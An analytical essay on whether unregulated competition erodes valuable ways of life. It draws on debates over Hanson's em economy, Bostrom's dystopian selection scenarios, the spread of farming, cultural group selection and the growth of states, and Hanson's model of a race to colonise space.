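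In the book, Hanson estimates that the em economy would take one month to double. He bases this partly on how quickly factories can produce machinery equal to their own, which he puts at one to three months, and partly on how much growth sped up when farming and then industry began. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a review first published on Econlib in June 2016. He points to bottlenecks such as zoning rules, scarce natural resources, and tasks that only biological humans can do, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that similar reasoning would have ruled out the earlier accelerations.

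Caplan may well be right that growth would be slow, but that wouldn't protect wages. If hardware were hard to build, copies would exceed the available hardware sooner, and workers would spend nearly everything they earned on renting it. Bottlenecks would, however, give people more time to regulate copying before the em population became enormous.

### The mindless outsourcers

An em living at subsistence may be unable to pay its rent if it spends 5% of its time or computing power on something unproductive. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that companies would have no reason to refuse a modified em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, and that copies of that one em could take over an industry. Bostrom describes two dystopian scenarios that this pressure might lead to.

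In the first, neuroscientists learn to separate uploaded minds into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the rest come under pressure to conform. Some might specialise in translating between rival standards. An upload rents an arithmetic module instead of doing arithmetic itself. It hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to study its goals and make its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves fall behind. The eventual result may be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

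Bostrom fears a world that lacks the right kind of machines. He compares its inhabitants to companies and states, which are complicated and powerful but which most people value only for what they do for the humans inside them. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a mind running on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons.

The scenario assumes that mental functions can be separated without losing much efficiency, that buying them from outside costs less than keeping them, and that the resulting system isn't conscious, and any of these assumptions could be false. Bostrom accepts that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module, so the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. He also refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that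 firms exist because using the market has its own costs. Similar costs might keep minds whole. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to settle whether the system would be conscious. If consciousness accompanies any sufficiently integrated process of perceiving, remembering and choosing, a colony of modules might be conscious, though perhaps in a way that we would find hard to recognise.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, the writer Kaj Sotala compares scenarios like this to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to replicate, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. By Sotala's account, after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. It no longer had to make a protein coat or infect a cell, so shorter strands copied themselves faster and took over. Sotala expects technology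 to similarly remove the constraints that make human traits useful, and he doubts that a singleton or anything else will prevent it.

Spiegelman supplied everything the RNA needed, whereas a worker has to produce something that others will pay for. So the experiment shows how quickly selection can remove useless parts, but not whether consciousness is one of them.

Alexander describes another route to an empty economy, based on his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. A company that makes car batteries replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Later, algorithm-run banks own its shares, and its customers are other automated companies that need batteries for their trucks. Each step raises efficiency, and at the end the economy grows without serving anyone. This route doesn't require uploads, but people would have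 to lose ownership at some point, because human shareholders could otherwise keep taking the profits and spending them.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario, minds stay conscious but stop doing most of what makes life worth living. Jokes, games, sex and parenting might give way to intense, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

This assumes that constant work produces more than work mixed with other activities, and that the most profitable work is dull. Both assumptions are questionable. Bostrom himself lists scientific discovery as an activity people value for its own sake, and it's also among the most productive things anyone does.

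Hanson makes a broader version of this objection in *Alexander on Age of Em*, another Overcoming Bias post. He says that workers who take breaks get more done, that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who build social relationships often beat those who only do their immediate tasks. Love and sex can help maintain those relationships. Human mental habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects competitors to repair and reuse them rather than discard them.

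Alexander is less hopeful because employers could alter ems as well as select them. They might suppress sexual desire, or apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of the brain without the side effects that limit such drugs today. They could raise the dose whenever an em began to daydream. If employers also controlled an em's reward centre, they could make it want only to do its current task.

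The evidence that workers need breaks comes from humans, who can't be restored from a backup. According to figures in Hanson's book, mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so a worker should spend roughly a tenth of the day resting. A hospital that kept restarting a rested copy of its surgeon would lose no time to rest. In jobs that depend on what happened last week, restarting would erase useful memories, so Hanson's argument for breaks holds up better. Competition might therefore leave managers and researchers with fairly human lives, but not workers in short, repeatable jobs.

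### Could play survive as a signal?

People were dancing, joking and showing off long before modern wealth protected them from selection. Biologists often explain such behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthier mates. Similarly, a good joke may show intelligence, and an expensive party may show wealth. Perhaps our descendants would still have to play to prove their qualities to one another.

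Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it. One is that many natural displays serve to attract mates, while uploads could reproduce by copying themselves. But uploads would still have allies and rivals to impress, and this reason doesn't cover displays aimed at them. Bostrom himself quotes a writer who counts the Moon landings as a prestige contest between nations.

His next reason, that advanced minds might have ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources, covers those too. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. Where an audit worked, it would remove the practical reason for display. But the firm would have to be trustworthy, and a scan may not easily reveal some qualities, such as how someone will behave in an unprecedented crisis.

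Finally, Bostrom says, a display can survive without being valuable in itself. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence and the pursuit of fashion may also be signals. Future signals might resemble a nightingale's song or a toad's croak.

Signalling is even less likely to preserve consciousness, because a signal must be observable and others can observe only behaviour. If an unconscious system could tell equally good jokes, selection for good jokes wouldn't protect consciousness.

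### How bad would such a world be?

Hanson doesn't regard the em world as a dystopia. Most ems would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness, dirt or physical exhaustion. They would have excellent entertainment in what free time they had, and they could retire comfortably when they were no longer competitive. Because nearly all of them would be poor, poverty wouldn't carry the low status it does in a rich society. He notes that almost every human lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, and asks readers to consider the em world from its typical residents' point of view before they fight to prevent it.

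The historical comparison doesn't reassure Caplan, who argues that parents who learned their child would earn a subsistence wage wouldn't feel better for hearing that most animals had lived that way. He also thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and then threaten the copies with pain. Free workers quit if an employer hurts them, but ems might be unable to leave. He says fear of execution motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists.

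Hanson replies that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that slaves have never been known for outstanding productivity. He thinks the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would make them more productive in the long run. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he reports that Caplan checked claims from a sample of the book's pages and judged about 80% of them wrong. Hanson's own count was 63%, or 31% without the disagreement over robot-like workers. He asked Caplan for studies showing that such workers, or tortured slaves, do best in modern jobs, because he had found none while researching the book.

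Hanson has the better evidence about human workers, but it has the same weakness as the evidence about breaks. Employers have never been able to hurt a creative worker, find that her output fell, and go back to an undamaged copy to try something else. Employers who could do this might learn to be kind, if kindness raises output, but they might also learn exactly how much fear works best in each job.

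Biological humans would instead have to worry about ems seizing their property. Caplan notes that humans own most of the wealth in Hanson's scenario, which he considers a great life rather than the marginal role Hanson describes. But he argues that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance of seizure per em generation adds up to about 40% in a year. Hanson answers that he offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans could live on their investments as retirees do. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan asks what is wrong with his calculation. The arithmetic is right if a human year spans about a hundred em generations, but it assumes the risk in each generation is independent. If a legal system that survives its first few em generations is likely to survive the next hundred, the total risk is lower.

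Alexander agrees with much of Hanson's forecast but disputes that the em world would be good. It might offer ample food, full employment and little crime, but so does the society in *Brave New World*, which still repels readers. He concedes that it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone really enjoys working eighteen hours a day. He argues, however, that people care about more than security and contentment, and may defend their values even if those values are provincial. If attention and reward could be fully controlled, he sees little difference between the ems and Land's empty economy.

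Hanson accuses Alexander of finding value only in leisure. Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his remaining time, and Hanson says he is just the sort of person an em economy would copy. Hanson adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he can't see why similar ems would have worthless lives. This is a good reply about the period Hanson's book covers, which lasts only a year or two of calendar time. But Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances, and Bostrom's scenarios concern what might remain after selection has run much longer.

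Even in the long run, a weak correlation between fitness and value wouldn't make the outcome worse than nothing. Assadi says it would be strange to assume a perfect correlation, but a future shaped by an imperfect one could still contain a great deal of good.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let μ be the average value of the ways of life that could arise, σ the standard deviation of their value, and ρ the correlation between value and fitness. If the relationship is linear, and competition selects a way of life z standard deviations above average fitness, then

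expected value of the winner = μ + ρσz

If competitiveness and value are uncorrelated, competition produces a way of life of average value. If their correlation ρ is 0.2 and the winner's competitiveness is z = 3 standard deviations above average, its value is expected to be 0.6 standard deviations above average. Someone who chose directly for value, and equally selectively, would get 3, so competition would lose most of the possible improvement.

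The expected result is worse than nothing only if the average possible way of life is bad or fitter ways of life tend to be worse. The mindless outsourcers don't meet this condition, since a world without conscious beings has a value of about zero on Bostrom's view. The joyless workers' lives might be slightly better or worse than that. The most serious danger is that suffering makes workers more productive, because competition would then favour it. Hanson and Caplan had only the records of human labour as evidence on whether suffering has this effect.

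## What competition between past human societies shows

Human societies have long competed for land and people, so their past offers a rough check on two steps in Bostrom's argument. If unregulated competition favours fitness, a way of life that supports more people should spread even where it makes them worse off. If local restraint fails, groups that keep to an older way of life should lose ground to neighbours who don't. Both seem to have happened as farming spread.

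### The spread of farming

Farming began in the Near East roughly 11,000 years ago, and people in several other regions later invented it independently. Assadi uses its spread as his main historical example of an outcome that nobody chose. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people. When their growing populations led them to fight foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. If a valley can feed either a hundred foragers or a thousand farmers, the farmers don't need to be better fighters. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, until nearly everyone lived by agriculture.

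The farmers' average advantage could have been small. If they rose from 1% of humanity to 99% over 8,000 years, then by the earlier formula for shares, their numbers grew only about 0.11 percentage points a year faster than the foragers', counting converts as growth. The real process went in bursts and halts, but an average difference too small to notice in a lifetime would have been enough.

Early farmers seem to have been less healthy than foragers. Assadi bases this on reviews by Clark Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009). In many regions, farmers' skeletons show more tooth decay, more signs of infection, and more of the enamel defects that form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. But James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that bone damage appears only in people who survived long enough for it to form, so a population with many lesions might have been the sturdier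 one. Height is a partial check on this evidence. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the skeletons of prehistoric Europeans with their DNA and found that early farmers were about four centimetres shorter than earlier foragers, after allowing for genetic differences in height.

Farmers multiplied despite their poor health. Settled women could have children at shorter intervals than women who had to carry infants from camp to camp, and the extra births outnumbered the extra deaths.

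Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farmers moved into Europe or foragers there copied them. Robert Sokal, Neal Oden and Chester Wilson (1991) compared gene frequencies among living Europeans with the dates at which farming reached each region. Some genetic differences correlated with those dates even after the researchers allowed for the distance between places, as one would expect if farmers had moved outwards from the Near East and mixed with locals on the way. But living people also carry traces of later migrations, some of which might have left a similar pattern.

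DNA from old bones has since settled most of this. In 2010 Wolfgang Haak and colleagues reported on a cemetery in Germany, about 7,000 years old, from the region's first farming culture. The people buried there had maternal lineages closest to those of the Near East. Later work on whole genomes traced most of the ancestry of Europe's first farmers to Anatolia. Forager ancestry rose again over the next few thousand years, so the farmers must have absorbed many of the people whose land they took. But within the Near East, the early farmers of Anatolia, the Levant and western Iran were genetically distinct from one another, so farming probably passed between neighbouring peoples there before some of them carried it abroad.

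Jared Diamond, who popularised the bleak view of early farming, called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose it for humanity. Individual families did choose to plant, perhaps for sensible reasons such as a bad season. But once a region had more people than wild food could support, they couldn't all go back to foraging, and a band that never took up farming would eventually have farmers for neighbours.

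Assadi calls this only a plausible reading of the genetic results, and his belief that most foragers would have voted against farming is a guess. Someone comparing lives in 5000 BC might well call the change to farming a loss, while someone today may be glad of it, since cities and modern medicine depended on it. So the case is good evidence that competition can produce outcomes nobody chose, but weaker evidence that those outcomes are bad.

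### Group extinction in New Guinea

Farming had an unusually large effect on how many people a piece of land could feed. Most institutions, such as a rule about sharing or a way of settling disputes, must have made less difference. Such customs can still spread if groups that have them outlast or outgrow groups that don't, a process called cultural group selection. How quickly they could spread this way depends on how often groups fail. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, estimated this from ethnographers' accounts of highland New Guinea before colonial contact.

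Richerson and Boyd, who wrote the study with a third researcher, summarise its results in *The Evolution of Human Ultra-sociality* (1997). In the five populations with usable figures, between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups went extinct in each generation, and they put the long-run rate for the whole area at 10% to 20%. Every new group formed by splitting from an existing one, usually a large and successful one, so it could start out with its parent's customs. At these rates, an institution that was rare at first but helped its group to survive could become common in about a thousand years.

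A simplified calculation gives figures of the same order. Let e be the share of ordinary groups that fail in each generation. Suppose groups with the new institution never fail, and surviving groups of both kinds split to replace the failed ones. The ratio of groups with the institution to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. At the median of the five rates, 16.7%, the institution spreads from 1% of groups to half in 25 generations, or about 630 years at 25 years per generation. If it only halves the risk of failure, the same spread takes 1,200 years. At the lowest of the five rates, it would take about 7,100 years even if the institution prevented every failure.

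Richerson and Boyd find some support for their estimate in western North America, where most people were hunter-gatherers. Archaeological and linguistic evidence suggests that major population displacements there also happened on a scale of about a thousand years.

None of this establishes that customs decided which groups failed. Richerson and Boyd admit that the highland ethnographies contain little evidence that cultural differences lasted long or were directly connected with extinctions. "Extinction" rarely meant that everyone died. Members of a clan that lost a war usually scattered and joined clans where they had relatives. They brought their customs with them, which would blur the differences between groups unless the newcomers conformed to their hosts. Richerson and Boyd think that people do tend to conform, but say the question needs more work.

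Peter Turchin, a complexity scientist who supports the general theory, makes a more damaging criticism in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, one of the populations in the study, about 35% of men died from causes related to war and 18% of clans disappeared in each generation. But the clans that fought each other mostly belonged to the same language group. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, and Turchin argues that so many could not have survived if whole peoples had often driven one another to extinction. Because cultures barely competed with one another, the high clan extinction rates probably overstate how strongly selection acted on the customs that distinguished them.

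Turchin's explanation is that steep mountains and dense forest kept wars small. Linguists call such regions "residual zones", and the Caucasus is another. In a "spread zone" such as the Eurasian steppe, one language can replace the others over thousands of kilometres, as Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages and Russian have each done in turn. Whether a way of life survived therefore depended partly on how easily its neighbours could reach it, as it did for some foragers on isolated islands.

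Other critics doubt that culture forms the kind of lineages that selection needs. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that people learn from many members of their community and from their surroundings, so a custom often has no clear parent. This objection is stronger against selection among individual habits than against selection among villages that split and take their institutions with them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but thinks people evaluate and redesign their institutions out of self-interest. Since individuals usually do well when their group does, this often produces institutions that help the group, especially in wartime. If Smith is right, institutions can change much faster than the New Guinea figures imply, though people may still be changing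 them in response to outside threats.

Richerson and Boyd also believe that competition between groups made people kinder to fellow members. They cite experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, in which subjects watched a woman apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Among subjects he had encouraged to empathise with her, about 90% offered to help even when they could easily stop watching, compared with about 20% of the others. The link to group selection is speculative, because genuine kindness might instead have evolved to attract partners. But a group whose members help each other will often beat one whose members don't, so there is some reason to think fitness and value overlapped in the past. Competition between groups would also have favoured hostility to outsiders.

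### War and the growth of states

Turchin's own research concerns larger societies. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500 as a grid of communities that fought their neighbours. Communities could acquire institutions that held large societies together but were a burden to maintain. Winners annexed territory and sometimes imposed their institutions on the losers. Horse-based military technology spread from the steppe and made wars more intense, while rugged land made conquest harder.

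The researchers compared where and when large states arose in the simulation with the historical record. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in the historical data. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16%.

That is a good fit for a simple model, but most of it depends on the modellers' assumption about where the military technology came from. Horses also carried traders and messengers, who would have helped a large state near the steppe whether or not war had selected its institutions. The historical data covered the extent of states, so the comparison could not directly test whether the institutions in the model held those states together.

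Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, statistically tested rival explanations for where large societies arose, using the locations of the largest societies over three thousand years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was nearer. They were not more common where the land was naturally better for farming. Here too, distance from the steppe was a proxy for the intensity of war.

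Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, using Seshat, a databank of coded information about past societies. They tried 17 possible predictors of complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, most notably the iron weapons and cavalry of the first millennium BC.

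The measure of war is again the weak point. According to Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms Through Time*, the researchers used the variety and sophistication of a society's military technologies as a proxy for the intensity of conflict. A rich and well-organised state can afford more kinds of weapon however often it fights, so a society's complexity may partly explain its weapons. Looking at which came first helps, but contact with wealthy neighbours could still have produced both the complexity and the weapons. *Nature* retracted a 2019 study that used the same databank, Seshat, to examine the origins of belief in moralising gods, after critics showed that its result depended on how the researchers had treated missing data.

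Despite these doubts, war probably played a significant part in the growth of states, since many grew by conquest. The studies are less convincing on how much of the growth came from selection among institutions rather than from rulers copying what they saw work.

### Practices that last despite their costs

Much of modern life doesn't look like the result of strict selection. Assadi's main example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it has generally been safer. He suggests that these countries forgo cheap energy and also suffer the illness and lost working hours that pollution causes. He adds that some political constitutions and many features of world religions have lasted a long time, though they don't seem to be the most competitive arrangements available.

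The nuclear example is limited evidence. A policy that makes a country 1% poorer without changing its growth rate causes a one-time 1% loss in relative size. The loss builds up only if the policy keeps slowing growth. Even if a country grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals, it would be just 5% smaller relative to them after fifty years. A government could change its energy policy many times before selection removed it.

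Some constitutions have lasted longer. The American one has been in force since 1789, and the same penalty over that period would have reduced the country's relative size by about a fifth. That loss would be undetectable among everything else that affected its growth. Such durable constitutions are also exceptional. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in 2009 that the typical national constitution lasts about nineteen years. Those that survive for centuries may do so partly because they help their countries compete.

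The same might be true of religions. *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) concludes from the Seshat data that war between societies, supported by available resources, played a major role in the evolution of religions that enforce moral behaviour. If so, the survival of these religions isn't clear evidence that competition was weak. But explaining why moralising religions spread doesn't explain a particular food taboo or day of rest, and many such details may be neutral or slightly harmful.

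Costly customs can persist because people punish those who break them. Richerson and Boyd describe "moralistic" strategies, in which people punish both those who break a custom and those who fail to punish the breakers. Such strategies can stabilise almost any behaviour, even an absurd one, for which their example is wearing a necktie to work. In such a group, nobody gains by abandoning the custom alone, so it may last until a competing group displaces this one or persuades it to change. If displacement takes a thousand years, a custom that has survived for three hundred may not yet have been tested by competition.

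Assadi gives two reasons why the present slack might be temporary. The first is that average income is far above subsistence, which lets societies keep inefficient practices. They might no longer be able to if growth ended and the Malthusian condition returned. The second is that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. Industrialisation began about 250 years ago, and its technology has changed several times since. If the New Guinea estimate is even roughly right, replacement between groups is too slow to have selected the best institutions for any one stage.

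The first reason depends on population catching up with wealth and the second on technological change slowing down, and neither is certain. Fast change also gives little protection to a practice whose disadvantages are obvious. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854. By 1876, though no foreign power had conquered the country, its leaders had introduced conscription, ended the samurai's hereditary stipends and forbidden most of them to wear swords in public.

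### Imitation, replacement and the missing comparison

Cases like Japan's make selection between societies hard to measure. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates the difficulty with "gangs" of lobster fishers. A neighbouring gang can see the antennas on a boat, work out that its crew uses radio, and copy them. It can't see a good bookkeeping system, but that system could still spread if gangs without it tend to fail. Direct evidence of how a practice passed between groups is rare outside the laboratory. Researchers usually have to infer how it spread from which groups adopted it, and even that record is thin for ancient societies.

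Which process was at work matters because imitators survive and have some choice about what to copy. In a 2016 commentary, Carlos Santana and colleagues noted that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a successful group's traits, citing the blending of religions. Japan copied foreign armies but kept its language and emperor. If competition works mainly through imitation, a lineage may be able to give up a few practices and keep most of what it values. That would help little in Bostrom's scenarios, where the winners gain their advantage by giving up leisure or consciousness, which are what a eudaemonic agent most wants to keep.

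Even when one population clearly replaced another, we may not know why. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2018) found that newcomers with steppe ancestry replaced about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries of 2500 BC. We can't tell from the genes alone whether this happened because the newcomers' institutions were better suited to war or herding, or because disease had thinned the earlier population before they arrived.

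No past case includes the singleton that Bostrom proposes as a remedy. Large empires suppressed competition within their borders but always had rivals outside. Assadi points out that Stone Age technology made global coordination impossible. Foragers facing the spread of farming could not have agreed on a limit with people thousands of kilometres away, so their defeat is no evidence about whether such an agreement would have held.

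## The race to settle unclaimed space

Foragers and farmers competed for land that people were already using, but most of the universe is unused, as far as anyone knows. If rival lineages reach it without a common authority, each star system may go to whoever lands there first. Hanson's 1998 model of such a race makes the second step of Bostrom's argument precise, but its result depends heavily on how far a spacecraft can fly in one trip.

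### What the model assumes

In the model, a "seed" is a craft that flies to an empty star system and builds a colony from local materials. The colony later launches seeds of its own.

Hanson assumes that colonies are free and have differing values, that no one can enforce ownership of empty systems, that technology has stopped improving, and that star systems are much alike. The colonists can start with the same values, as long as those values change easily enough for differences to appear. He thinks ownership would be especially hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. He leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend a settled system.

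These assumptions satisfy Lewontin's conditions if a colony's offshoots inherit its habits. The race must also last enough generations for the habits that spread fastest to take over the leading edge.

### The frontier condition

The following quantities describe one generation of settlement:

- R is the resources a colony has built up when it launches its seeds.
- C is the cost of one seed.
- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight, on average.
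- x is the distance a seed flies before it lands.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, including the colony's growth and the flight.

At the leading edge every target is still empty. A colony launches R/C seeds and one in A survives, so the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R/(C·A)

The lineage at the very front is the one whose habits maximise x/T, its average speed, subject to G ≥ 1.

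If a lineage at the front had G = 2, its colonies would double in number every generation. Some of them could trade part of that growth for speed by launching sooner or flying farther, and they would pull ahead without dying out, leaving the others behind. A lineage with G below 1 shrinks every generation until it disappears. Selection therefore pushes G to exactly 1 at the front, where settlers have turned all their surplus into speed.

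A simplified case shows how much a lineage loses by spending on other things. (The example is an illustration and doesn't come from Hanson's paper.) Let a colony start with one unit of resources and grow at a constant rate g, and let seeds die at a constant rate b per light-year, so that A = exp(bx). If seeds fly at speed v, then G = 1 requires the colony to grow for (bx + ln C)/g years before launching, and the frontier speed is

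x/T = 1/(1/v + b/g + ln C/(gx))

On long hops the last term becomes negligible and the speed approaches 1/(1/v + b/g). With v = 0.5c (half the speed of light), g = 0.01 per year and b = 0.001 per light-year, the frontier moves at 0.476c. A lineage that diverts half its growth to things that don't speed up settlement, such as music, has g = 0.005 per year and moves at 0.455c. After a million years it is about 21,600 light-years behind.

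A lineage that diverts 1% of its growth falls only about 230 light-years behind in a million years, but faster rivals can also outflank it. On a flat frontier, a faster lineage that starts from one point spreads sideways at √(w₁² − w₂²), where w₁ is its frontier speed and w₂ is the slower lineage's. Against the lineage that diverts 1%, this is about 0.015c. The frontier would need 210,000 years to cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years wide. In that time, the faster lineage would take a strip about 3,100 light-years wide on each side of its starting point. Against a lineage that diverts half its growth, each strip would be nearly 30,000 light-years wide.

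The example exaggerates how long a hop can be. If a seed requires 1,000 times a colony's starting resources, a hop of 10,000 light-years requires the colony to grow 22-million-fold and launch 22,000 seeds. A hop of 100,000 light-years would take more than 10⁴³ seeds, which no star system could supply. In Hanson's own model, growth slows as a colony uses up its system, which limits the length of hops. If the death rate per light-year is constant, colonists at the front wait to launch until growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that settlers of this type wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until its economy had started to slow down.

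### Life at the front and behind it

Since G equals 1, on average only one of the seeds that a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony, whether it launches ten or ten trillion.

When losses are this high, hardy seeds are extremely valuable. Under a constant death rate, doubling a seed's hardiness reduces A to its square root. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million seeds twice as hardy, or a thousand four times as hardy.

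Bad luck makes many colonies fall behind the front, into regions where others have already taken the best systems. Their descendants stay longer in each system before launching and accept poorer targets. They still favor speed, because they inherited their preferences from ancestors who won by staying near the front, so they leave alone systems that can support only slow growth. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

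He hoped this would explain why the sky looks empty. An alien wave might have passed our region long ago and left the starlight, the gas clouds and even a few good star systems unused. If so, we should see a wall of activity at some distance, and nearby resources that could support very fast growth should be oddly scarce.

The resources that the first wave leaves behind are more important for the question of values. Hanson admits that slower waves, whose colonists would have quite different preferences, might follow the first and use what it had passed over. He mostly sets these waves aside, but they could cover a lot of space. A wave moving at 79% of the leader's speed would at any date have covered about half the leader's volume, since 0.79³ is 0.49.

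Hanson's 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes how his frontier might look in a million years. Its settlers put almost nothing into luxuries and don't care what state they leave a system in. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals, though he says they can still find value and happiness. Lineages that cooperate closely might do best, because they would avoid sending two seeds to the same target and could keep outsiders away.

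The chapter also revises the account of what happens behind the front. A lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if a few members occasionally drop out of the race and settle down. They could fill the empty systems around them, and Hanson expects that later arrivals would need too many resources to dislodge them. Selection at the front only weakly disfavors lineages that leave such settlers behind, so the settlers could live in almost any way.

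Most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the front. If the chapter is right, the race determines whose descendants live there but not much about how they live, so a grim frontier is weaker evidence of a grim future. People who wanted to choose the future still wouldn't control it, however, because everyone who stays behind the front descends from lineages that were fast enough to get there first. Hanson adds that local selection might eventually favour some of those who stay over others, but he doesn't analyse this.

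He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that nobody coordinates in time. While the economy near Earth is still growing fast, richer and more advanced expeditions could overtake anyone who left without permission. Once growth slows, colonists who leave fast enough could soon be beyond the reach of threats or rewards from home.

### How much would the race burn?

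The title of Hanson's 1998 paper, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", suggests that the racers would waste most of what they were racing for, but neither the paper nor the chapter gives a figure. The model would still work if they wasted only a millionth of it.

Physics limits how much travel time a craft can save by using more energy. The energy needed to accelerate a craft of mass m to speed v is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about 3.5 times the energy and raises the speed by 0.9%. Over 100,000 light-years, the faster craft arrives about 900 years earlier. Any further increase in energy could save at most about another 100 years.

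Stopping is harder than starting if the craft has to carry its own fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated the mass that a probe would need at launch to bring a 30-gram self-copying machine to rest:

| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31,100 kg |
| 0.8c | 0.21 kg | 13,600 kg | 32 billion kg |
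| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 trillion kg | 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg |

The last figure is more than the mass of Jupiter. Each kind of rocket has a speed beyond which going even slightly faster takes an impractical amount of extra fuel, and competitors with the same technology would probably travel close to that speed. A magnetic sail that braked against the target galaxy's magnetic field might raise it.

The racers might also be unable to burn most resources quickly enough. A star releases its energy over billions of years, and a colony that waited to collect it would lose the race. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. If later inhabitants can use even a modest part of the remaining mass, the starlight that the racers used or ignored would be a small loss. But the technology for using that mass might also let the racers burn it.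 By Ord's figures, matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, and settlers who could do this quickly would have far more energy for the race.

Lineages that can't fly any faster might still compete by sending more seeds, or armed escorts for them. A simple economic model of lobbying contests fits this case. Suppose n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each gets a share equal to its share of the total spending. In equilibrium each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they waste resources worth (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is half for two rivals and 95% for twenty.

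This assumes that using more resources always secures a larger share. If one seed that arrives first can hold a system against a thousand that arrive later, there is little reason to send the thousand, and much less is wasted. Large waste is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely, and it probably depends more on fighting over systems than on travelling to them.

### Launching straight to distant galaxies

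Hanson's settlers move from system to system because their seeds die on long flights. Armstrong and Sandberg reject this picture, arguing that, apart from the risk of collisions, a distant galaxy is as easy to reach as a near one because the probe only has to coast for longer. They also argue that stopping at stars on the way would waste time. In their plan, a civilisation launches probes directly at every galaxy it can reach, and each probe builds a new launch site on arrival and sends more probes to the stars of that galaxy. Two or three stages would reach every star.

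The energy for the launches would come from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that self-copying machines could build it out of the planet Mercury in about 31 years, because each new collector would help to power the mining. The civilisation would then send two 15-tonne probes to each of 762 million galaxies, using fusion rockets travelling at 80% of the speed of light. The launches would use as much energy as the swarm collects in six hours. If the self-copying machines weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use about 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is around a millionth of the Sun's lifetime.

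If this works, selection at the frontier has almost no time to operate. A type that doubled its share of the total at every stage would increase that share only eightfold in three stages. The settlers of a distant galaxy would have whatever values the builders put on board, if the machines copied them accurately.

The probes' death rate shows how large the disagreement is. At 0.99c, Armstrong and Sandberg expect that it would take a little over thirty launches to get one probe across 13 billion light-years, the farthest it could go, so they plan to send forty to each galaxy. This implies a death rate b of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per light-year, roughly four million times lower than in the illustration above. With that value and g = 0.01, losses in flight would put a lineage that diverted half its growth only about 25 light-years behind in a billion years.

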